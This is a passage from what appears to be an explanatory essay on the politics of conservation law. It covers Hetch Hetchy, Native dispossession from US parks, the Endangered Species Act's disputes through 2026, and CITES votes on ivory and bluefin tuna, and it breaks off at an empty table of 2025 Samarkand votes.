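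The House passed the bill, known as the Raker Act after the Californian who introduced it, by 183 votes to 43 on 3 September 1913, with barely half of its members voting. *New York Times 6 Hetch Hetchy editorials in 1913* (1913) urged the Senate to stop what the newspaper called a steamroller. After a week of debate, the Senate passed the bill by 43 to 25 on 6 December, with 27 senators absent, and President Woodrow Wilson signed it on 19 December. The city finished the dam in 1923. Water from the valley reached San Francisco in 1934, 21 years after Phelan told Congress that the need was "pressing and urgent".

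Muir died in December 1914. In August 1916 Congress created the National Park Service to run the parks and leave them "unimpaired for the enjoyment of future generations". The agency's *Remember Hetch Hetchy* (2013) calls public disapproval of the Raker Act one of the driving forces behind its founding, and the National Archives says more cautiously that the loss "helped justify" it. The timing fits, but there were other reasons to want such an agency. Until then no national body looked after the parks, and troops had enforced the rules in Yosemite. Stephen Mather and Horace Albright, who built up the park system, also promoted it to Congress as good for business. The loss of Hetch Hetchy probably helped them, because it had shown how little protection the name "national park" gave by itself. San Francisco had spent years looking for a sympathetic official, and the parks had no permanent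 staff to argue against the city.

### The people who already lived there

In the Yellowstone debate of 1872, Representative John Taffe of Nebraska asked whether the park would infringe on land that a treaty had set apart for the Sioux. Dawes answered that "the Indians can no more live there" than on the cliffs of Yosemite Valley. Another member moved to end the discussion, and the House voted. Taffe's question was the closest the debate came to a defence of Native rights, but his concern was whether settlers were allowed in. In the exchange, which Haines prints, he said that he had never considered the treaty a treaty.

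Dawes was wrong about the people. A Shoshone group known as the Sheep Eaters lived in the Yellowstone mountains, and several other tribes hunted or travelled there. Runte, writing much later in National Parks Traveler, accepts that Native people had occasionally lived in Yellowstone, if only in summer, but thinks Dawes was right by nineteenth-century standards. Under the act, anyone who settled on or occupied the land was a trespasser, to be "removed therefrom".

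Mark Spence's *Dispossessing the Wilderness* (1999) is the standard history of what followed. Spence argues that the government had to create uninhabited wilderness before it could preserve any, and he supports this with the histories of three parks. In 1880, Yellowstone's superintendent, Philetus Norris, got Crow, Shoshone and Bannock leaders to promise that their people would stay out of the park. An 1868 treaty had guaranteed the Shoshone and Bannock the right to hunt on unoccupied federal land. But in 1896 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about elk hunting south of the park, that this right had ended when Wyoming became a state.

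In 1895, the Blackfeet sold the mountains on the western side of their reservation, now part of Glacier National Park, to the United States. They kept the right to hunt, fish and cut timber there as long as the land remained public. Congress made it a park in 1910, and the government then treated those rights as extinguished. A militia drove the Ahwahneechee out of Yosemite Valley in 1851, during the gold rush. Some came back and lived there for generations, many working in the tourist trade, until the Park Service gradually pushed them out and destroyed their last village in 1969.

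Conservation caused only part of this. The militia of 1851 was fighting for miners, 13 years before anyone protected the valley, and the government was confining tribes to reservations across the West. Conservation's role is clearest at Glacier, where the Blackfeet lost their rights when the land became a park. Karl Jacoby shows in *Crimes against Nature* (2001) that poor white settlers lost out too, because conservation laws turned the hunting and woodcutting they had always lived on into poaching and theft. In Yellowstone, the army enforced the rules from 1886 to 1918.

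These losses hardly appear in the roll calls. In 1872 most Native Americans were not US citizens, and no member of Congress answered to the Shoshone. In 1871 one Montana newspaper proposed that Congress keep Yellowstone for "all mankind, (Indians not taxed, excepted)", using the legal phrase for Native people outside the political system. A historian who relied on the 65 votes against the park would find the settlers' objections but miss those of the Shoshone, much as one who looked only for protests would miss the villagers around the Dominican magnolia reserve.

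The settlers took part in the contest over Yellowstone and lost, while the Shoshone did not take part. Their position was somewhat like that of the wildlife, although the act had a clause against the wanton destruction of elk and no similar protection for the Shoshone.

### How often governments take protection back

Yosemite lost a third of its area in 1905 and the use of one of its finest valleys in 1913. *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues, 2019) collects cases from around the world in which legal changes relaxed a protected area's rules, shrank it or abolished it. Conservation scientists call these changes protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement (PADDD).

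"The uncertain future of protected lands and waters" (2019) records 3,749 legal changes that weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed 519,857 square kilometres from protection, slightly more than the area of Spain, and relaxed the rules in another 1,659,972. The United States accounts for 269 of the changes and the Amazonian countries for 440. Some 62% were associated with industrial-scale extraction or development, such as mining, and about 28% with land claims and local use.

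Most of the changes are linked to industries that stood to gain from the land, which fits the idea that interests that lost the first political contest tried again. If whole societies had lost interest in nature, one would expect protections to lapse for all sorts of reasons. The 28% is different because a government that shrinks a park to settle a land claim may be returning land to the people the park displaced, and not everyone would count that as a loss for protection.

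These numbers count legal acts, so they give a minor rule change the same weight as the abolition of a whole park and leave out parks that loggers destroy without any change in the law. Golden Kroner and colleagues date 78% of the changes to 2000 or later. Part of that increase must come from the many protected areas that governments have created in recent decades, and older changes are probably harder to find, so the figure is weak evidence that reversal has become several times more likely for any given park.

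Most protected areas have also kept their protection. The world now has more than 20 million square kilometres of protected land, and governments have removed protection outright from an area equal to a few per cent of that. The remaining protections may have lasted because nobody wanted the land, as Runte would suspect, or because somebody defended it.

In June 2025 Americans argued over a provision that Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, had added to that year's budget bill. It would have required the government to sell roughly two to three million acres of federal land in eleven western states, mainly, he said, to build houses. The sale would not have undone any national park, because the provision excluded the parks and covered ordinary Forest Service and Bureau of Land Management land, where people may hunt, camp and graze cattle under permit.

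Environmental groups opposed the plan, as did hunters and anglers, many of them conservative, who would have lost places to hunt and fish. Republican senators from Montana and Idaho also opposed it, and five House Republicans from western states threatened to vote against the whole bill. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill. Lee cut it back to Bureau of Land Management land near towns, then withdrew it on 28 June, saying he still believed the federal government owned far too much land. President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

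## The US Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is difficult to explain if people win conservation laws by defeating other people. According to Ballotpedia's *History of the Endangered Species Act*, the Senate passed its bill by 92 votes to 0 in July 1973, and the House passed a version by 390 to 12 in September. The House approved the final text by 355 to 4 in December, and Richard Nixon signed it on 28 December. In the Endangered Species Coalition's *Our Strongest, our Own, our so special*, an advocate who had just arrived in Washington at the time recalls thinking the bill was "totally noncontroversial" and giving it little attention.

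### Why almost nobody voted against it

Environmental laws were popular in the early 1970s, and Nixon had asked Congress for a stronger law on endangered species. But members of Congress also seem to have misjudged what they were voting for. The legal historian Shannon Petersen argued in *Congress and Charismatic Megafauna* (1999) that most of them thought they were protecting large, well-loved animals such as bald eagles, grizzly bears and whales. The act also covered plants and nearly every kind of animal except insect pests. Witnesses told Congress that habitat loss was a greater threat than hunting, but few members connected this with a particular dam or forest in their own states.

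Section 7, the provision that later caused the most trouble, was a few lines long. A 1966 law had required federal agencies to protect endangered species only so far as this was practicable and consistent with their main purposes. Some 1973 bills kept a similar qualification, but the final Act left it out. Steven Yaffee's *Prohibitive Policy* (1982) credits much of the Act's strictness to a small group of officials, congressional staff and environmental lobbyists. They met little resistance because hardly anyone outside the group foresaw the effect of omitting the qualification.

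Perhaps the contest over protecting species began only when people could see the costs. If so, any opposition before 1973 should have come from people who could already see a cost, and it mostly did. Fur traders had fought an earlier law that restricted imports, and state wildlife agencies worried about losing control over animals they had always managed. The same legislators should also have divided once other costs became visible. Congress weakened the Act in 1978, and López and Sutter's *Ignorance in Congressional Voting* compares senators' votes in the two years. It finds that party and the senators' own policy preferences mattered little in 1973 but were key in 1978. Party could hardly have mattered in 1973, when the final vote was 92 to 0, so the 1978 result is more informative. It fits the idea that senators had learned what the Act would cost, but the environment may simply have become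 a more partisan issue.

Opinion polls count against the rival explanation that the country wanted the Act in 1973 and later changed its mind. Jeremy Bruskotter and colleagues (2018) compared surveys taken over about two decades and found that roughly four in five Americans consistently supported the Act, while about one in ten opposed it. The public seems to have kept liking the law while particular people fought over how it affected them. But people can tell a pollster they support endangered species without giving anything up, much as members of Congress seemed to give up little by voting to protect them in 1973.

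The vote is therefore an exception to the claim that protections come out of contests, though a smaller one than 92 to 0 suggests. People who find the appeal to conservation hopeful can fairly cite it, because when protection seemed to require little sacrifice, almost everyone in Congress was willing to grant it, and supporters did not have to defeat any opponents first. Later events are a better guide to what people will do when protection requires a large sacrifice.

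### How the Act binds people who object to it

The Act protects a species only after the government lists it as endangered, or as threatened, which means likely to become endangered. Anyone may petition for a listing. The US Fish and Wildlife Service handles most species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service most marine ones. Since 1982 the Act has required them to decide solely on scientific and trade data, so opponents of a listing can't argue at this stage that saving the species would cost too much.

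Section 7 then restricts federal agencies. It also reaches private projects that need a federal permit or federal money. Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) sets out the process, which runs roughly like this:

1. The agency asks whether its project may affect a listed species. If it concludes that there will be no effect, it can go ahead.
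2. If there may be an effect, the agency consults whichever of the two wildlife services is responsible.
3. If the effect may be harmful, the service writes a biological opinion on whether the project is likely to jeopardise the species' survival or damage its critical habitat, meaning areas that the government has designated as essential to it.
4. If the service expects jeopardy, it looks for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", such as moving a road or slowing ships down. If it finds one, or expects no jeopardy, it states how many animals the project may accidentally harm without breaking the law.
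5. If no acceptable alternative exists, the agency must give up the project or seek an exemption.

In practice agencies rarely reach the last step. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li (2015) examined all 88,290 consultations that the Fish and Wildlife Service recorded between January 2008 and April 2015. They found no project that the Service had stopped or extensively altered because of jeopardy to a species or damage to critical habitat. This finding undercuts the complaint that section 7 routinely blocks development. The section may still have an effect, because developers who know the rules can change their plans before consultation begins. The figures also leave out the National Marine Fisheries Service, which deals with salmon and whales.

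Section 9 makes it illegal for anyone, including private landowners, to "take" an endangered animal, which the Act defines to include killing, trapping, harassing and harming. The meaning of "harm" matters greatly to forest owners. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Finalize Rescission of “Harm” Definition Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) explains that the Fish and Wildlife Service had, since 1981, counted serious damage to habitat as harm if it actually killed or injured animals, for instance by stopping them from breeding. Landowners and logging interests challenged that definition, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1995. A landowner could still get a permit to harm some animals during lawful work, usually in return for a plan to make up for the damage.

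The Act lets private parties enforce these rules, even against the government. Under its citizen-suit provision, anyone who sees a violation can give written notice and, after 60 days, sue in federal court. They must also have legal standing, which generally means showing that the violation injures them. A judge can order an agency or a company to stop, and can make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs. The provision lets people who value an animal enforce a rule that officials would rather ignore. Opponents of protection can use it too. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts to use it to argue that the government had gone too far in protecting two species of fish.

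Such suits can last more than two decades. Merrill, in *Trump renews battle over salmon, dams in Columbia River basin*, describes litigation that began in 2001 over salmon and 14 federal dams in the basin. In 2023 the Biden administration promised $1 billion for the fish in an agreement with tribes, conservationists and the state of Oregon. The Trump administration withdrew from the agreement in June 2025. The plaintiffs went back to court and won an order the following February, and the government appealed. None of the agencies' biological opinions for the dams had satisfied the lower courts.

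Advocates also lose in court. In August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a claim over new air quality standards by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that often sues under the Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Affirms EPA’s “No Effects” ESA Determination* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that the rule would not affect listed species. The agency therefore did not have to go beyond the first step of section 7.

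### The Tellico Dam

The Los Angeles Times article *On 25th Anniversary, Endangered Species Act Elicits Admiration, Ire* traces the first sign of conflict over the Act to a dam in Tennessee and a fish called the snail darter. The dispute over the dam was older than the Act. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. The dam would add a little electricity, but TVA mostly hoped the lake would attract industry and recreation. The project displaced more than 300 families, many of them farmers, and would flood a popular trout river and the sites of old Cherokee towns. Opponents had already delayed it in court under another environmental law.

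In August 1973 the zoologist David Etnier found a small, unfamiliar fish, later named the snail darter, in the river. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act four months later. Hiram Hill, a law student at the University of Tennessee, asked his teacher Zygmunt Plater whether the fish would make a good subject for a term paper. Hill and Plater petitioned the government to list the fish, and after it did so in 1975, they sued TVA under the act's citizen-suit provision. The district judge accepted that the dam would probably wipe out the snail darter but refused to stop a project that was about 80% complete. The appeals court reversed his decision.

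In *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that TVA could not finish the dam, because doing so would wipe out the fish. Chief Justice Warren Burger read section 7 literally, as requiring agencies to make sure that their actions did not destroy a protected species. He concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", partly because it had dropped an earlier qualification that agencies protect species where practicable. TVA argued that Congress had shown it wanted the dam by continuing to fund it. Burger replied that an appropriation does not implicitly repeal another law.

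Justice Lewis Powell dissented because he thought it absurd to apply the Act to a dam that was nearly finished before anyone invoked it. He predicted that Congress would soon step in. Petersen's history gives some support to his view of what legislators intended, since most of them had surely not meant to protect a three-inch fish at the expense of a $100 million dam. But Burger applied the text they had passed. People who had never agreed to give up a dam for a fish had to stop building it because their representatives had agreed to a general rule five years earlier.

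That November, an amendment by Senators Howard Baker of Tennessee and John Culver of Iowa created the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials who could exempt a project from section 7. People soon called it the God Squad, because it could let a species die out. The members are the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and someone from each affected state. An ordinary exemption requires at least five members to agree that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it matters regionally or nationally.

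The committee took up Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused to exempt it. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that although the dam was about 95% complete, its benefits did not justify the cost of finishing it. In this first review, the snail darter kept its protection largely because the dam was a bad investment. On the same day the committee allowed the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming to go ahead, on conditions meant to protect whooping cranes downstream.

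Baker and his allies then bypassed the committee. In June 1979 Representative John Duncan of Tennessee added a rider to a spending bill in a nearly empty House, and no one read it aloud. The rider required TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. The Senate at first resisted, then accepted it in September by 48 votes to 44. President Jimmy Carter signed the bill, and TVA closed the dam's gates on 29 November.

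This dispute had every sign of a contest that was missing in 1973, including a reversal by a handful of votes. The advocates' motives are not entirely clear. Some cared about the fish, but farmers wanted their land back and anglers wanted the trout. The snail darter probably delayed their defeat, and if they had not sued on its behalf, perhaps nobody would have. Biologists had moved some of the fish to another river, and others later turned up elsewhere. The government took the species off the list in 2022. In 2025 researchers at Yale argued from genetic and physical evidence that it had never been a separate species, which Plater disputes.

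### The northern spotted owl

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests in the Pacific Northwest whose trees were worth a great deal of money. In 1987 the Fish and Wildlife Service refused to list it. Environmental groups sued, and a federal judge found that the Service had disregarded its own experts. The Service listed the owl as threatened in 1990.

Environmentalists were open about wanting to save the forest as well as the owl. Andy Stahl of the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund told a conference in 1988 that if the owl had not existed, they would have had to genetically engineer it. Loggers and people in sawmill towns concluded that the owl was a pretext. Environmentalists could value the owl and also use it as a legal tool to save trees they valued more, since no statute gave a forest as much protection in court as the owl had.

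The Endangered Species Act was only one of the laws that stopped the logging, though the usual story is that it shut down the industry by itself. In 1991 Judge William Dwyer halted timber sales in the national forests across the owl's range, mainly under a different law that governs how the Forest Service manages those forests. He accused the agencies of "a deliberate and systematic refusal" to obey the laws protecting wildlife.

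On forest land managed by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) in Oregon, the Act mattered more directly. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that 44 planned timber sales would jeopardise the owl, and the BLM asked the God Squad to exempt them. In May 1992, the committee voted five to two to exempt 13 of the sales. Environmental groups sued, alleging that the White House had privately pressed members for their votes. An appeals court ruled that such contacts would be illegal and ordered an inquiry. By then Bill Clinton had replaced George H. W. Bush as president, and the new administration preserved the owl's protection by withdrawing the exemption request.

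The Clinton administration adopted a regional plan in 1994 that cut federal timber harvests to a small fraction of their 1980s level. Northern spotted owls still continued to decline, partly because barred owls, a larger species from the east, moved into their forests.

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

The committee did not meet again until 31 March 2026, when it exempted all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act. Its earlier decisions had concerned particular dams and timber sales.

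The exemption for Gulf oil drilling relied on Section 7(j), a clause that nobody had tried before. It says that the committee shall grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent this finding on 13 March to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who chairs the committee. All six officials voted in favour. *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections* (Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp, 2026) reports that the members said the clause left them no discretion to vote otherwise. If they were right, one official had in effect made the decision alone. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act doesn't make clear whether the usual application, hearings and findings must come first.

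The animal most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. The marine fisheries service estimated in its most recent assessment, from 2022, that 51 remained. In 2025 it concluded that oil and gas work could jeopardise the species unless companies took precautions, including measures to stop ships from hitting the whales. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, cites a federal study that attributes the death of about 17% of the population to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026) reports scientists' warnings that losing even one more whale could push the species toward extinction.

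Hegseth argued that lawsuits by environmental groups threatened to halt production in the Gulf of Mexico while the United States was at war with Iran and Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz. The Gulf of Mexico supplies about 15% of American crude oil. His opponents replied that the Act had never slowed production there. A judge struck down the government's biological opinion for the Gulf in 2024, and companies said that work could stop without one. But the judge delayed the ruling's effect, and the fisheries service wrote a new opinion before the old one lapsed. The exemption was a very broad response to a legal risk that had not caused a shutdown.

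Environmental groups challenged the exemption in several courts but had not won by December 2026. In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed their case against the 2025 biological opinion because the exemption had made the case moot, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). In November a district court in Washington dismissed three suits against the exemption itself. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses Challenge To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports that the court held that Congress had sent all such challenges to the courts of appeals. The court did not decide whether the exemption was lawful.

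Environmental groups had also filed petitions in the appeals courts, but the courts combined them with the oil industry's petitions in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The groups then asked the court to dismiss theirs. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) reports that only the industry and the government remain in that case, and that argument is set for 6 January 2027. The companies dispute whether the committee can attach protective conditions to an exemption. The groups had 60 days to appeal the November dismissals, so the courts may still have to decide whether Hegseth's use of the clause was legal.

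The Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 still protects the whale, and it has no equivalent of the God Squad. But the exemption covers current leases and any that the government issues through 2029, and it is permanent unless certain conditions arise. A future president who wanted to protect the whale could find the exemption hard to undo.

### Attempts to change the law and its rules

Presidents can change a good deal without Congress, because the Act leaves many details to regulations. In July 2026 the Trump administration cancelled the old definition of "harm". According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026), companies may now log, mine or drill in an endangered animal's habitat as long as they don't kill or injure the animals. Officials said they were returning the Act to its original meaning and respecting property rights.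 The proposal had received 357,699 public comments.

The change took effect on 14 September 2026. National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA "Harm" Definition* (2026) explains that federal agencies must still avoid jeopardising species under section 7, so the rule matters most to private landowners whose projects need no federal approval. Conservation groups said they would sue. *Bipartisan bill would block Trump ESA rule* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, sponsored a bill to reverse the rule.

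Other rules have changed with each administration. The Fish and Wildlife Service used to give newly listed threatened species most of the protection that endangered ones get automatically. It ended this practice in 2019 under Trump, restored it in 2024 under Joe Biden and ended it again in 2026 under Trump, according to National Law Review's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026). Neither biology nor public opinion, which moved much less, can explain these reversals.

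Congress has found it harder to change the Act directly. In March 2025, Bruce Westerman, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced a bill that would have slowed the listing of species, sped up their removal, and given states more influence. He said that activists had "weaponized" the law. Republican leaders cancelled a House vote on the bill on 22 April 2026 because some of their own members would not support it. Common Dreams' *In 'Major Earth Day Win,' House GOP Cancels Vote* quotes an advocate who credited the cancellation to more than 58,000 emails sent to elected officials. The emails may have helped, but an advocacy group has an interest in believing that they did.

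Later that year the Act's critics had more success with a larger bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal approval of power lines, pipelines, wind farms and other projects. It passed the House 249 to 176 on 1 December 2026, and Trump signed it two days later. The Legal 500's *Permitting Reform Bill Would Amend ESA* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in early November, when it cut the time for a full section 7 consultation from as much as 150 days to about 100 and let states take over some consultations. Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* reports that the House version gives opponents 150 days to bring certain lawsuits, including some under the Endangered Species Act, and limits what judges can order in some cases. These changes do not change the ban on killing endangered animals, but they make the Act harder to enforce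 against the government.

The bill divided usual allies. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* lists unions, clean-energy companies and fossil-fuel groups among the bill's supporters, and many environmental groups and Native American tribes among its opponents. WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026) adds that some environmental groups backed it because they hoped it would speed up wind and solar construction. Some people who wanted to protect nature therefore voted or lobbied for less protection of particular habitats, because they thought the climate mattered more. Most of the bill did not concern wildlife, so the vote did not measure support for wildlife alone, but the contrast with the 355 to 4 vote is striking.

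### Who gets protected, and how quickly

Tellico and the owl are famous because people fought over them. Most species get no news coverage, so several economists have looked for political influence in larger datasets.

Amy Ando (1999), in *Waiting to Be Protected under the Endangered Species Act*, asked whether interest groups could change how long a species waits for a listing. She used duration analysis, which estimates what makes an event happen sooner or later. She analyzed the wait before the Fish and Wildlife Service formally proposed a listing separately from the wait between the proposal and the final decision. She found that opposition could substantially lengthen the time to listing and support could shorten it. The Service was officially applying science, and if it had considered only extinction risk, neither side would have influenced the timing. Delay matters because a species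 has almost none of the Act's protection while it waits.

Later studies have also found signs of pressure, though they did not repeat her test exactly. Patrick Rawls and David Laband (2004) found fewer listings in states whose representatives sat on House subcommittees that oversaw the budget of the Interior Department, which includes the Service. States differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Emily Puckett and colleagues (2016) examined 1,338 species listed between 1974 and 2014 and found a median wait of 12.1 years, although the law allows about two. The wait varied with the type of organism, who had petitioned and whether anyone had sued. Erich Eberhard and colleagues (2022) found that the median wait fell from about nine years in the 2000s to about three in the 2010s. In 2011 the Service settled lawsuits by promising to decide on hundreds of waiting species, which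 probably accounts for much of the drop.

Berry Brosi and Eric Biber (2012) examined whether lawsuits that speed up the listing of some species might delay it for more threatened ones. They compared species that citizens had petitioned or sued for with species that the Service had chosen itself. The citizens' species were at least as threatened, and more likely to conflict with development. This suggests that outsiders mostly chose species that deserved protection, including some that officials had political reasons to avoid.

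Andrew Metrick and Martin Weitzman (1996), in *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, studied both which species the government listed and how much was spent on them. Using government reports of spending on individual species, which began in 1989, they ran regressions to see which traits of vertebrates went with higher spending. They compared "scientific" characteristics, such as how endangered a species was and whether it had close relatives, with "visceral" ones, such as its size and whether it was a mammal or a bird. The degree of danger helped predict which species the government listed. But larger animals got more money, and, with other traits held constant, species in greater danger got less. Just over half of the money went to ten species, with the bald eagle first and the northern spotted owl second.

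Spending on a species does not always reflect how much people like it. Larger animals could receive more money because they cost more to protect, since a grizzly bear needs far more land than a salamander. In the government's report for 2020, about half of the roughly $1.2 billion went to Pacific salmon and steelhead trout. These fish have admirers, and tribes have treaty rights to catch them, but they also swim past federal dams whose operators have spent decades in court over the fish.

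None of these studies can show why anyone took a side. A letter in favour of listing a fish counts as support whether its author loves the fish or owns a farm that a reservoir would flood. At Tellico, both kinds of people wanted the same ruling.

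## CITES and the whaling moratorium

The Endangered Species Act can stop an American company from importing ivory, but not a company in Hong Kong. No single country can make rules for everyone who hunts whales on the high seas. Governments that want to protect such animals need other governments to cooperate, including some that profit from killing them.

### How CITES came about and how it decides

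In 1963 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and private groups, called for a treaty on trade in threatened species. IUCN recounts that governments then knew little about each other's wildlife laws, and even less about whether they were enforced. It circulated a first draft in 1964 and sent later drafts to every member of the United Nations.

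The United States also had a commercial motive. The 1969 import law that fur traders had fought also required the government to seek an international agreement, which would keep foreign competitors from taking over the business American traders lost. In early 1973, delegates from 80 countries negotiated for three weeks in Washington. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Celebrating 50 years of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* (2023), the United States was the first of 21 original signatories. A political science overview titled *CITES* describes the treaty as reflecting mainly Western concerns from the start.

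The treaty lists species in three appendices. Appendix I is for species that trade threatens with extinction, and it bans nearly all commercial trade in them. Appendix II allows trade if the exporting country certifies that the trade won't harm the species' survival. A country can put its own species on Appendix III to get help from other countries in controlling the trade.

Any CITES member can propose a change to Appendix I or II. Each member has one vote, and a proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting yes or no support it, so abstentions and absences don't count. A member that dislikes the result can enter a reservation within 90 days, and the others then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species.

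A reservation is of limited use because the seller still needs a buyer. Members agreed in 1981 that countries without a reservation on an Appendix I species would not trade it commercially with countries that had one. A reservation can also leave a more endangered population with weaker trade controls than a less endangered one. When members moved most saltwater crocodiles from Appendix II to Appendix I in 1979, France entered a reservation and declared its trade in them exempt from the treaty, while still applying the Appendix II rules to a less endangered population that had stayed on that list. Members have since recommended that a country with such a reservation keep applying the Appendix II rules to the animals that were moved.

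CITES's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the Parties* (2022) require the chair to hold a secret ballot if any delegate requests one and ten others support the request. Under an earlier rule, delegates had to vote openly on whether to vote secretly. Species Survival Network's *SSN on Secret Ballots* notes that the open vote made it possible to identify the countries that wanted secrecy.

Conservation groups and businesses can attend CITES meetings and speak, but they cannot vote. In 2025 Brazil proposed moving brazilwood, the wood used for most fine violin bows, to Appendix I, and a society of bow makers warned that this could devastate their trade. The members kept the tree on Appendix II, banned commercial exports of wild-cut wood and let musicians travel with their instruments.

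Most environmental treaties decide by consensus, but CITES members can vote. John Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, and Jinfeng Zhou, who runs a Chinese conservation foundation, think members would never have listed most of the sharks and timber trees now under CITES without voting. In 2022 a proposal to list requiem sharks won by 88 votes to 29, so fewer than half of the 184 members had voted for it, and Scanlon and Zhou wonder how willingly the rest will carry it out. But they report that countries on the losing side usually accept the result without entering a reservation. Opinions can also change after a vote. Members rejected a proposal on hammerhead sharks in 2010, narrowly passed a revised one in 2013 and listed more hammerheads by consensus in 2022.

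### The ivory ban of 1989

Philippe Sands and Albert Bedecarré described the dispute over ivory in a 1990 law review article, *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*. About 675,000 African elephants died in the 1980s, most killed by poachers. CITES listed the species on Appendix II, and exporting countries had set quotas since 1985, but Sands and Bedecarré thought the quotas were too high to help much. Smugglers passed poached ivory off as legal. Burundi, which had no elephants, traded hundreds of tons of ivory a year.

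African governments disagreed about whether to ban the ivory trade. Kenya and Tanzania were losing their herds and wanted a ban. In July 1989 Kenya's president burned $3 million worth of ivory to show support for one. Zimbabwe and Botswana, whose herds were growing, led the opposition. According to a British government file, *The 7th Conference of the Contracting Parties to CITES*, they argued for managing elephants, culling some and policing poachers better. They said a ban would hurt rural communities and the conservation programmes that ivory helped to fund.

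Hong Kong, one of the largest buyers, warned that its ivory workers would lose their jobs under a ban. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Vote Bans Ivory Trade* reports that the ivory trade also supplied two-thirds of the budget of CITES's own Ivory Trade Unit. Campaign groups lobbied for the ban and answered legal arguments against it, and Britain had been pressing its European partners since June for a complete ban.

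In October 1989, CITES members voted in Lausanne on a proposal from Somalia to move the African elephant to Appendix I. The Los Angeles Times article *Key U.N. Committee Votes for Global Ban on Trade in Ivory* gives the result as 76 to 11, with four abstentions. Some of the eleven had threatened to leave the treaty, so supporters added a clause under which experts could later recommend that countries with healthy herds resume trading.

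Several countries on the losing side then opted out by entering reservations, including Botswana, Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. China also entered one. David Trippier, a British environment minister, had welcomed the vote and said he was sorry that some southern African states planned to enter reservations, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Trade of rare and endangered species in Hong Kong* (1989). A few months later Britain itself entered a six-month reservation on behalf of Hong Kong, whose dealers held hundreds of tonnes of ivory. A Times headline reported that critics called this a "stab in the back".

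The southern African countries' reservations to the ivory ban achieved little because Japan, a major buyer, didn't enter one. Ivory prices fell after the ban, and poaching eased in much of East Africa for some years, though governments there were also spending more on patrols. In 1997 members moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II and approved a single sale of stockpiled ivory. A second sale followed in 2008.

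### Bluefin tuna in 2010

In March 2010, at a meeting in Doha, Monaco proposed putting the Atlantic bluefin tuna on Appendix I. Decades of heavy fishing had depleted the species, and a single large fish could sell for tens of thousands of dollars in Tokyo. Japan, which bought most of the catch, lobbied hard against the proposal. Its embassy served bluefin sushi to delegates on the evening before the vote, and Japan said it would enter a reservation if it lost.

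The European Union, which had large tuna fleets of its own, proposed a version with a delay. That version lost by 72 votes to 43. Monaco's proposal then lost by 68 to 20, with 30 abstentions. Many developing countries voted with Japan because they feared for their own fish exports or thought a fisheries body should manage fish stocks.

That body was the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which the fishing nations run. In November 2009, while Monaco's proposal was pending, it had cut the 2010 quota for the eastern stock from a planned 19,950 tonnes to 13,500. It kept catches low for several years, and the stock recovered. In 2021 IUCN moved the species from "endangered" to "least concern".

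Japan's side can argue that the tuna never needed CITES, but the timing suggests that the fishing nations cut their quota partly because they feared losing the vote in Doha. If so, the advocates lost the vote but still got much of what they wanted, from people who hoped to keep catching the fish.

### Samarkand in 2025

The most recent conference took place in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, from 24 November to 5 December 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CITES CoP20)* (2025) reports that members considered 50 proposals and added 77 species to the appendices. They approved many proposals by consensus, including one to put the okapi, a forest relative of the giraffe, on Appendix I. Japan opposed that proposal but chose not to block it. Four of the contested votes, all by secret ballot, went as follows.

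| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Yes votes as a share of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
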